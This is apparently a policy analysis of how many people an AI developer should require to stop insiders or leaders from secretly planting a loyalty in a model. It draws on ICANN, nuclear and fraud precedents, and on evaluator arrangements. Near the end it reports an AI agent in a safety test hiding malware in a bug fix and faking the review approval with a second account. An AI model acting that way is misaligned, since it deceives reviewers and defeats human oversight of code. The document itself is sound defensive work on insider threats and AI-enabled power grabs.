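To set a target, the developer chooses the largest risk it will accept, *T*, and finds the smallest whole number of duties, *k*, for which *P* = *f*^*k* is at most *T*. Here *f* is the chance that a single duty has a corruptible holder.

With four holders per duty and a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the target is two people if *p* is 0.1%, three if it is 1%, and five if it is 5%. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000,000 raises these targets to three, five and nine. The guess about *p* therefore matters at least as much as the choice of tolerance.

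The tolerance should depend on the harm. A developer might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone secretly slants a model's product recommendations, but accepting the same chance of a secret loyalty that each model could pass on to its successor would be reckless. The developer also has to state the period the tolerance covers, since a 1 in 1,000 risk for each model adds up to about 1% over ten models.

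### The risk that more people cannot remove

All of this assumes that people decide independently whether to join a plot. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance, *q*, that a company leader or an outside group directs everyone who holds a duty. The total risk is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*P*, which can't fall below *q* however many duties the developer adds.

| Chance that a given holder is corruptible | Total risk with two duties | Three duties | Five duties |
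|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02 in 1,000 | 1.00 in 1,000 | 1.00 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1.06 in 1,000 | 1.00 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 35 in 1,000 | 7.4 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |

If *p* is 1%, requiring a third person removes more than half of the total risk, while requiring a fourth and fifth removes only about 6% of what is left. If *p* is 5%, going from three people to five is still worthwhile. If *p* is 0.1%, requiring even a third person removes almost none of the risk, because nearly all of it comes from common direction.

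If someone has to recruit each holder separately, *q* should fall as the developer adds duties, because directing five people is harder than directing two. A different calculation, given below, covers that case. The floor represents only the cases where whoever is in charge controls all the holders, however many there are. The 1 in 1,000 is as much a guess as *p*, but any value above zero sets a floor. To lower the floor, a developer has to choose holders whom no single person can direct, such as Noor at the invented developer.

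### Seven people for the internet's root key

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has published a target based on a dishonesty rate. Its root key authenticates the top level of the domain name system, which computers use to find websites. Someone who secretly misused the key could make forged records look genuine.

It takes at least seven people in four roles to reach and use the hardware that holds the key, according to the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) from IANA, the part of ICANN's operations that looks after the key. An administrator and an internal witness must enter the safe room together. Two safe controllers each open a different safe. Three of seven "crypto officers" then use their own physical keys to open the deposit boxes that hold the activation material.

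IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025) still puts the chance of finding a colluding group below one in a million, "assuming a dishonesty rate of 5%" among these trusted people. IANA offers no evidence for the 5%, but it at least states the assumption.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives the staffing figures needed to check the claim. Each of the two sites needs at least two administrators, two witnesses, two controllers for each safe, and seven crypto officers. At a 5% dishonesty rate, a role with two holders has a 9.75% chance of including a dishonest one. There are four such roles (counting the controllers of each safe separately), so the chance that all four include a dishonest holder is 0.0975⁴, or about 9 in 100,000. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying these two chances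 gives about 3.4 in 10 million for one site, or roughly 7 in 10 million for either site, which is consistent with IANA's claim.

But IANA would prefer four administrators and four witnesses in total, and lets them serve at both sites. With that staffing, the chance rises to about 1.2 in a million for one site and 2.5 in a million for both. The extra staff make the ceremonies easier to run but raise the risk slightly above the stated limit.

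With a dishonesty rate of 1%, the one-site figure with minimum staffing would be about 5 in a trillion, roughly 64,000 times lower. An AI developer can therefore learn more from IANA's method than from the precise odds. IANA chose a pessimistic rate and published it along with the numbers of people, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

IANA also bars anyone from holding more than one trusted role, which fits the formula's assumption that a different person holds each role. The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or the company Verisign. At least three of the seven people therefore don't work for ICANN, so an ICANN executive can't order all seven to take part.

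The Internet Society explains that in an emergency ICANN's staff could get around the crypto officers' keys by forcing their way to the credentials, which are in the same building as the signing hardware. This would take fewer people, but it wouldn't be covert as long as somebody honest would see the broken box before the signing key was used to do harm.

An AI developer couldn't bring together seven people for every change to its training data. IANA can gather that many because it uses the key only in planned, scripted ceremonies. The comparable events at an AI developer are the rarer ones, such as approving the final weights or changing who controls the permission system. A strict rule for those events wouldn't cover the daily changes to training data, so the overall threshold could still be two people.

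### Two people and other barriers for nuclear weapons

The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons has a narrower purpose. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), it exists to stop "a lone individual" from performing an incorrect or unauthorised act on a weapon or a critical component. Two is the smallest number that achieves this, so the rule doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people are dishonest. It doesn't guarantee protection if both people are dishonest.

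The US Air Force requires each of the two people to have passed a reliability programme and safety training, and to be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Merely having the opportunity to tamper with a weapon while alone in a restricted zone is a reportable violation. An AI developer that adopted this standard would investigate any period in which one person could have changed a model alone, even without evidence that they had.

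The Air Force allows exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, but says exercises don't count as emergencies. A developer's exceptions need similar limits, because otherwise any urgent product launch could become a reason to skip the second person.

The second person is also only one of several barriers. The US Department of Defense combines personnel rules with physical security and features of the weapons themselves. It also bars people who have "Sigma 14" access, which covers secrets about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Someone who knows how to defeat the safeguards therefore needs help from someone who can get to the weapon. If a second approval is an AI developer's only barrier, the nuclear precedent doesn't show that two people are enough. (The rule restrains the people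 who handle the weapons and not the president, who has sole authority over their use under the US Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024).)

Civilian nuclear facilities also have to consider insiders who work together. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020) has one section on evaluating measures against colluding insiders and another on protracted theft, in which an insider takes a little at a time. An AI developer can test its defences in a similar way, first against one insider and then against every pair, and check whether either could get a change through in small pieces that nobody would notice separately.

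### What detected frauds show about accomplices

A target of two may not be enough, because dishonest employees often work together. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* analysed 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Among cases where the number of perpetrators was known, almost half involved more than one.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
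|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Frauds by three or more people outnumbered frauds by exactly two. If conspirators came together only by chance, larger groups would be much rarer than smaller ones. The figures suggest that dishonest people recruit others, or that some workplaces make dishonesty more likely for everyone in them. Either would violate the formula's assumption of independence and make *P* too low.

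Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, vendors 29% and customers 11%. An AI developer that counts only its own staff could therefore miss likely conspirators at the firms that supply its training data.

These figures cover only detected frauds. Larger groups may be easier to catch, because any member can talk and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, or they may be harder to catch, because members can approve each other's work. Each examiner described only the largest case they had recently investigated, and larger groups tend to steal more, so the survey probably overstates how often people collude.

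Some of the frauds also required a partner by their nature. Corruption, which includes bribery, occurred in 45% of all cases, and 62% of corruption cases had more than one perpetrator. A bribe usually needs someone to pay it, so a second perpetrator in a bribery case doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had to get around a separation of duties.

The survey can't give a value for *p* either, because it doesn't count the employees who had the chance to commit fraud and didn't. It suggests that checking for criminal records would do little to lower *p*, since 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with or convicted of fraud.

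### What two, three and five people buy

An insider acting alone has to get the change past every other person on the route. If each of them independently stops a bad change 90% of the time, no matter how many others are checking, the insider succeeds in 10% of attempts when the threshold is two people, 1% when it is three and 0.01% when it is five.

A recruited pair is two people who have already agreed to cooperate. If they hold the right permissions, a threshold of two doesn't stop them. At a threshold of three, they must also get past one honest person, and they succeed in 10% of attempts. A threshold of five raises that to three honest people and cuts the rate to 0.1%. ACFE's figures suggest that such pairs are more than a remote possibility, even allowing for the survey's bias towards large cases.

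A foreign intelligence service can keep recruiting after someone refuses. Suppose it approaches the four holders of each duty one by one until one agrees. Each person has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of reporting the approach, which ends the operation, and an 80% chance of refusing without reporting it. The service's chance of recruiting someone for a given duty is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³), or about 30%. It needs a recruit for every duty, so its chance of success is about 9% with two duties, 3% with three and 0.2% with five.

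| Threshold | Lone insider, per attempt | Recruited pair, per attempt | Intelligence service, per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10% | Certain | 9% |
| Three | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Five | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The percentages are only illustrations, and the columns aren't directly comparable because an insider may be able to try many times. But they show how much the benefit of extra people depends on the attacker. Going from two duties to five cuts the risk by a factor of about 16,000 against unconnected insiders with *p* = 1%, but by a factor of only about 40 against this intelligence service.

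The service might do better than the table suggests. It could get its own officer hired, which would fill one duty without the risk of approaching anyone. A threshold of five would then offer only as much protection as a threshold of four. The service could also fill some duties by stealing credentials or relying on careless reviewers.

If the chance that someone reports an approach rises from 10% to 30%, the service's chance of success with three duties falls from about 2.6% to 1.0%. Adding a fourth duty instead would reduce it to about 0.8%. A developer that makes it safe and easy to report an approach might therefore gain nearly as much protection as it would from another required signature, without slowing down everyday work.

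Requiring two people is the minimum defence against a lone insider, and it works only if the second person really checks. Three is a more sensible target for ordinary insiders, because a recruited pair would still have to get past an honest third person. In the example with *p* = 1%, requiring three also brings the independent risk well below the floor. The third person should have a different team and different loyalties from the other two. Requiring five makes sense for rare, critical steps if an intelligence service is a realistic threat or the developer thinks *p* could be as high as 5%, though it would not stop an attacker who can direct all five.

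## Setting a target against a leadership faction

The targets for ordinary insiders assume that plotters have to work with whoever already holds the permissions. Lee, who runs the invented developer, doesn't have to. A leadership faction is a group that includes senior executives and can appoint, dismiss and reassign staff, and change rules. It can therefore choose whom it needs to recruit and change how many recruits it needs.

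Auditors call it management override when senior managers set aside controls that bind everyone else. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, treats it as a risk in every organisation and requires auditors to test for it even when they have no reason to suspect anyone.

### What leaders can do that other insiders cannot

A leader's simplest power is to waive a control. Lee could tell Gus that a launch is urgent and that Noor can review the change next week. If Gus believes this, he is an unwitting helper and Lee has recruited nobody. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them, so a later investigation is also less reliable when the suspect is an executive.

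Leaders also choose who holds each role, so an executive can appoint a data reviewer who is already corruptible, rather than hoping the current one is, as an ordinary plotter must. If a reviewer refuses to take part, this delays the executive by only the few weeks it takes to install a successor, whereas it would have ended an engineer's plan.

Lee could declare a training run confidential and restrict it to three people. Everyone else who might have noticed something odd would then lose access for what looks like a good reason. Forethought expects that chief executives or government officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems, citing security or productivity.

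Finally, leaders can change the rules openly without revealing why. Forethought imagines a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical instructions, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity, so the system is built to obey any legal instruction. Nobody needs to conspire, but the company loses a group of people who might have refused to insert a secret loyalty.

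All of these powers have ordinary uses in urgent launches, confidential projects and reorganisations, so an assessor can't treat every use as a warning sign. But the assessor can find out how many people it takes to use these powers.

### The threshold for changing the rules

A developer therefore also needs to count the fewest people who could change the rules and then complete a route under the new ones. Anyone who takes part in both stages counts once. If this count is lower than the ordinary threshold, it is the developer's actual threshold.

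Requiring Noor's signature on every route gives the invented developer a threshold of three people. But suppose Lee alone can rewrite the policy that requires the signatures. Lee could abolish them, take the necessary permissions and make the change, so the threshold is one when policy changes are counted. Requiring Kim to approve new policies would formally raise that threshold to two, but Kim works for Lee and may not be an independent check.

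Requiring Noor to approve changes to the rule would be better, because Lee would then need someone outside the management line. But Lee and Noor together could still remove every other required signature, so two people could get around the three-person requirement. The threshold would be three only if changing the rule also took at least three people.

If a majority of a five-member board has to approve any change, Lee appears to need three directors, for a total of four people. That count is right only if the directors would recognise a dangerous change. If they approve whatever management presents as routine, they are unwitting helpers, and the number falls back to one.

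The count also has to account for the power to appoint people. Lee may be unable to change the rule about Noor's signature but able to replace Noor. The count would then be two, because Lee and a compliant successor could change the rules together. For each protected role, an assessor should ask who can appoint its holder, who can dismiss them, who sets their budget and who decides what information they see.

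### How a faction recruits

The recruitment model for an intelligence service also applies to a leader, except that a leader can keep finding substitutes for people who refuse, so adding more subordinates does little to stop the plot. Let *a* be the chance that a person accepts, *r* the chance that they report the plot and end it, and *s* the chance that they refuse silently.

The chance of eventually filling one role is *a* + *sa* + *s*²*a* and so on, which adds up to *a*/(1 − *s*). Since *a*, *r* and *s* add up to one, this equals *a*/(*a* + *r*). Silent refusals drop out of the answer, because with unlimited substitutes they only cost time. If the plot needs *m* recruits, it succeeds with probability

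(*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*m*

For ordinary colleagues, the ratio *a*/(*a* + *r*) might be 0.6, meaning three people would join for every two who would report. For loyalists the leader handpicked, it might be 0.95. Nobody has measured either figure at an AI developer.

| Recruits needed | Ratio of 0.6 | Ratio of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 36% | 90% |
| Three | 22% | 86% |
| Five | 8% | 77% |
| Ten | 0.6% | 60% |

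Requiring ten recruits pushes the collusion's chance of success below 1% when the ratio is 0.6, but it takes 90 recruits when the ratio is 0.95. No company could require 90 signatures, so a developer facing a leader with loyal staff has to lower the ratio instead of raising the number of people required.

Substitutes are limited in practice, because few people can run a large training job or administer a permission system. If *n* people are qualified for each role, the chance of filling a given role is (*a*/(*a* + *r*)) × (1 − *s*^*n*). The next table gives the chance of finding five recruits when half of all approaches end in silent refusal.

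| Qualified people per role | Ratio of 0.6 | Ratio of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 2% |
| Two | 2% | 18% |
| Four | 6% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 8% | 77% |

When few people are qualified for each role, a refusal can stop the plot even if the person who refuses tells no one. If only one person is qualified, their refusal is enough. But an executive who can hire from outside, or declare a junior colleague qualified, can replace anyone who refuses. Scarce expertise therefore protects against the plot only when there are also limits on who may appoint the experts.

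Controlling the complaints channel also helps a leader, nearly as much as having a staff of loyalists. Suppose *a* is 30% and *r* is 20%, so the ratio is 0.6. If nine out of ten reports go to someone who works for the plotter and buries them, only 2% of approaches lead to exposure. The ratio then rises to about 0.94, and the chance of finding five recruits rises from 8% to 72%.

The model overestimates the plotters' chances in one respect, because people who refuse and stay silent still know about the plot. If half of all approaches end in silent refusal, a leader who finds five recruits leaves behind five refusers on average. If each refuser has a 10% chance of speaking up later, the chance of success with loyalists drops from 77% to 48%. On the other hand, a sensible leader would approach the most loyal people first, and their agreement may sway the others.

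### Three, nine and two and a half years

Court and regulatory records show how long leadership groups have kept secrets, though none of these cases involves changing an AI model's goals. The closest case in form is that of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX told customers that its software automatically closed the positions of traders who ran short of collateral, but the code secretly exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm owned mostly by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried. The exemption let Alameda spend other customers' money.

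According to US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaints from 2022 and testimony at Bankman-Fried's 2023 trial, two of FTX's most senior engineers, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, put the exemption into the code on his instructions. They and Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. At least four people therefore knew important parts of the scheme, although not all of them knew everything from the start. Another developer, Adam Yedidia, testified that he learned of Alameda's huge debt to FTX months before FTX collapsed, asked Bankman-Fried about it and stayed on.

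The exemption existed from 2019 until November 2022. It came to light after the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay. A second reviewer would probably have changed little, because the two engineers best placed to review the code were already part of the scheme.

The emissions fraud at Volkswagen involved more people and lasted longer. In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 US guilty plea, the company admitted that in 2006 its engineers began designing software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the exhaust controls fully only during those tests. Some employees objected, but a manager told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In the recruitment model, the objectors were silent refusers or became recruits under pressure.

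The statement gives no total for how many people knew. Prosecutors in the United States and Germany charged more than a dozen, and about 40 employees destroyed documents as the investigation advanced, though some of those 40 may have learned of the fraud late. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen misled regulators for another year, until an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials about the software in August 2015, ending about nine years of secrecy.

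Volkswagen is a strong counterexample to the claim, sometimes made, that a plot involving dozens of people must leak quickly, particularly because many of those involved were subordinates with nothing obvious to gain beyond keeping their jobs.

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting: 1998–2007* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 cases in which the SEC alleged accounting fraud at US public companies. COSO, a body set up by American accounting associations, commissioned the study. The SEC named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of the cases, and the frauds lasted 31 months on average. These figures come from the SEC's allegations, and more people may have known about the frauds than the SEC named.

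The COSO figures also can't show what usually exposes such frauds, because every case in the sample reached the SEC. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Various others, including journalists and industry regulators, exposed the rest, and no single source exposed most of the frauds.

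All of this evidence comes from secrets that were exposed. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), by the same three economists, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which brought sudden scrutiny to its former clients. The average of 31 months therefore describes only frauds that were detected. Undetected frauds may have lasted longer or ended without anyone noticing.

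FTX and Volkswagen also had to deceive people who could check the result. FTX's customers could ask for their money back, and researchers could measure a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Outsiders might have no comparable way to test a model for a narrow secret loyalty until the model acted on it.

### One key outside the leadership

The recruitment model suggests a standard with two parts. Every route should require at least one person whom the leadership cannot appoint, dismiss or bypass, and nobody should be able to loosen the rules without notice and a delay. The invented developer meets the first part once all three routes require Noor's signature, the change that raised its executive-level count to two.

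Suppose a plot needs five hand-picked loyalists and has a 77% chance of finding them. The developer adds an outsider who would have a 5% chance of agreeing to join if asked. The outsider checks every request and recognises a bad one.

| What the developer adds | Plot's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% |
| Five more loyalists | 60% |
| One outsider whom leaders can't replace | 4% |
| The same outsider, who signs 70% of requests without looking | 55% |
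| An outsider whom leaders can replace with a loyalist | 74% |

Requiring approval from one independent person protects against a leadership faction far more than requiring it from five more subordinates, but almost all of that protection disappears if the outsider is careless or replaceable. A list of required signatures would not show either problem. Requiring an outsider's approval also does not change the common-direction floor if the person who directs the insiders can direct the outsider too.

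The delay applies to changes to the rules themselves. If a change takes effect 30 days after everyone affected has received its text, people who would lose their veto can object while they still have it. Thirty days is too short if the outside key-holder is a committee that meets once a quarter, because the notice period could end between meetings. A developer could handle emergencies without exempting every change by letting leaders tighten controls immediately and delaying only changes that loosen them.

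Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, support this general approach but concede its main weakness, which is that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They argue that one leader couldn't remove some safeguards, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, and that others become harder to remove if they cost little and enough people understand the reasons for them. They also think that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards can keep them from ever considering it.

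An outside key can deter a plotter if it makes installing a secret loyalty a bad bet, even if the attempt could still succeed. A plotter with a 77% chance of success might go ahead even if the prize were worth only a third of what they would lose by failing. With a 4% chance, the prize would have to be worth 24 times that loss. Deterrence needs a real penalty as well as a good chance of exposure, and the penalty is uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne think that the threat of prosecution deters some insiders, but they point out that American espionage law clearly applies only when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court that has tested it on employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model. An executive with broad authority over the company's systems would have an obvious defence, and someone who expects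 to control a government might not fear the courts.

Outside keys slow down work, which is a good reason to reserve them, like IANA's ceremonies, for rare steps such as a model's final approval. But every route to changing the model's goals has to pass through one of those steps, or the leadership will use a route that doesn't. The key also doesn't protect against a data change that the outsider has no way to detect at final approval.

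A more serious objection is that the outsider might be the greater danger, especially if it is the state. Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside AI company leaders as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In the same report, it recommends more government oversight but warns against centralising AI development in a single project, and calls for safeguards against a coup in any such plan. A developer can reduce the danger by letting outsiders block changes but not make them. An official with only a veto can't install a loyalty alone, but could still use the veto as leverage by refusing to approve anything until the company did the government a favour.

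On balance, the standard is a sensible target for the few steps that could give a model a lasting loyalty, but it is excessive for ordinary product changes. Its value depends mostly on who holds the key.

### Who could hold it

A committee of the company's board has the best formal position, since a board can dismiss a chief executive and has a legal right to the company's information. But chief executives often influence who joins the board, and directors they helped appoint may feel loyal to them, as Khanna and colleagues suggested in their study of corporate fraud. Directors also tend to depend on management to explain technical matters, so they may sign something they don't understand.

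A formally independent board may be unable to use its authority against a popular leader, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The dispute didn't involve tampering with a model, and the employees may have been right.

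An outside audit firm has professional standards and a reputation to protect, but the company it audits pays its fees. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, and it failed to stop one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. Since 2002, US law has made a board committee, not management, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. An AI developer could copy that arrangement. Audits usually happen after the event, so an auditor raises the collusion threshold only if the company can't release a model without its signature.

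Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still a good one, because an auditor nobody checks is another single person or firm to corrupt.

The company that supplies a developer's computing power could in principle refuse to run a training job, or to load a finished model, without a valid outside signature. This is hard to bypass because it doesn't depend on anyone at the developer obeying a rule. However, the provider wouldn't know how the training data will change the model, so it would be enforcing someone else's judgement. Many providers are also not independent of the developers they supply. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic. If a developer owns its data centres, as xAI does, there is no outside provider that could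 refuse the job.

A government agency is the only candidate that the leadership definitely can't dismiss. It could also protect people who report wrongdoing and punish those who retaliate. Even without plotting a coup, an agency can fall short if it lacks staff who understand model training or if its officials hope to work for the companies they supervise. An elected leader who is friendly with a chief executive could also tell the agency not to intervene.

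Requiring two outsiders from different institutions to both sign would guard against the capture of either one. But each extra veto adds another organisation that can delay the work or make demands.

### What embedded evaluators can see and stop

Embedded evaluators, outside researchers working inside a developer, became the most prominent proposal in late 2026. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also say an AI company shouldn't own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. These conditions would remove much of the leadership's control over evaluators who might otherwise be outsiders in name only.

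Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI towards meeting them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content.

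METR is the only evaluator at this level so far. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other significant business.

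OpenAI's terms are tighter. In September Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. In November the company announced four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement didn't meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, and objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

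Transluce openly describes the limits of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones a plotter might corrupt first. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints there directly.

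Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

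Assessors' contact with staff matters most when the plotters are leaders. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved a list of employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who suspected an executive would therefore risk alerting the company by talking to Apollo. This is the buried-complaint problem from the recruitment model. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

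The assessors are also mostly not looking for secret loyalties. Apollo is investigating whether models try to subvert their own controls, and METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Either might find a secret loyalty by chance, but a person who planted one in a different run could escape both. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A purchase would have made these outside assessors OpenAI employees.

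Under the terms made public so far, these evaluators can examine evidence and publish conclusions, but changing a model's goals in secret doesn't require their approval. They add to the collusion threshold only as witnesses, and only for changes they would recognise in time. To make their approval necessary, a developer would have to give them the power to stop a release and access to the training data and code behind it.

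### What the accord and the law require

As of December 2026, companies have promised more independent checking than before, but neither their pledges nor the White House Accord on Super Intelligence meets the candidate standard. Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. It is voluntary and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one page long. Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

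Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. The companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team test those controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and assign oversight to an independent board committee. The accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

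In principle, this gives each company two possible key-holders, the auditor and the board committee, but neither can veto changes to a model's goals. Experts also raised concerns with Reuters that the companies choose their own evaluators. The accord's controls focus on dangerous capabilities and on models gaining unauthorised access to other systems. A company could comply with every layer without checking whether its chief executive can secretly alter training data.

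ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its assessments support its commitments under the accord. The September pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI are separate and also voluntary, so both companies could narrow or withdraw them. An access agreement that a company's leaders can decline to renew is weaker, by the test of who can change the rules, than one that a board committee or a statute protects.

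Legal duties exist mainly at state level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The company regularly reports these complaints to its directors and officers, but must withhold a complaint from any director or officer accused in it.

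Under the recruitment model, that exclusion is important because it makes it harder for an accused leader to bury a report. But the law doesn't cover the whole problem. Gus administers permissions, so he may not count as someone who manages safety risks, even though he might be the first to receive an improper request. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk by large-scale harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, arising in particular ways. A newly installed loyalty that the model had not yet acted on might not clearly qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees more broadly when they report a suspected breach of the law, but Gus would need reason to believe that secretly changing a model's goals was illegal.

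State officials can also act after the event. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. No chief executive can veto such a lawsuit, and the threat of one may deter some leaders. But a lawsuit wouldn't put anyone independent in a position to block a leader's change to the model while it was still secret.

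## Raising the threshold and keeping it there

When a developer's threshold is too low, the order in which it adds measures matters, because some have no effect until others are in place. Adding a signature wherever that causes the least trouble often achieves nothing. If the invented developer had begun by dividing up the duties on its training data, Gus could still have changed the model alone, by editing its instructions or by granting himself access.

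### What to fix first

The first route to fix is the one that takes the fewest people, because the overall threshold can't rise until that route's does. This is often easy, since very weak routes tend to be leftovers, such as an old administrator account or a settings file that half the company can edit. If another route is just as weak, the fix won't raise the overall threshold, so the assessor should recalculate after every fix.

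When several routes require equally few people, the permission system should be fixed first, because whoever controls it can undo every other fix. Nobody should be able to give themselves a permission, either directly or through an account they control. Gus can still administer access if Jun has to approve each grant. This makes people wait longer for access, and it fails if an older means of access still works, such as a master password for the cloud account or a script that runs with Gus's former permissions.

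Expiring permissions also help. Anthropic's public log of updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a non-binding list of planned controls from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Under that plan, nobody would keep permanent high-level access to model weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a reason, confirming the request on a hardware device and getting another employee's approval.

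The next measure is to bar people from approving their own changes. Review software already records who wrote each change, so the ban mainly takes up a second person's time. It is easy to evade if an author can get a harmless version approved and then alter it, so an approval should cover only the exact version the reviewer saw. The ban also fails if one person controls two accounts. The security blog ai.rud.is, in its post on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes such a case from a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. An AI agent with internet access hid malware inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to fake approval for it. A person could do the same wherever accounts are easy to create.

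Once two people have to take part, the developer can require them to come from different teams, as the invented developer did. This raises the team-level threshold without adding a signature, but reviewers from another team take longer over each change. The rule is also weaker if people can choose who reviews their changes, because they can pick the outsider who asks the fewest questions. Random assignment from a pool of competent reviewers prevents this. If one reviewer in a pool of five is corrupt, a plotter has a one in five chance of drawing that reviewer, and the other four may report what they see.

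Limiting the number of roles per person helps on long routes where a few people hold several duties. It adds no steps to anyone's work, but it stops people from covering for each other. At the invented developer, with Noor's signature on routes 2 and 3, every route takes at least three people even if nobody gives up a duty on the training data. The limit would still bring a third team into route 1, which Ivo's and Jun's teams could otherwise complete between them. A developer that cares only about the number of people could keep those jobs as they are.

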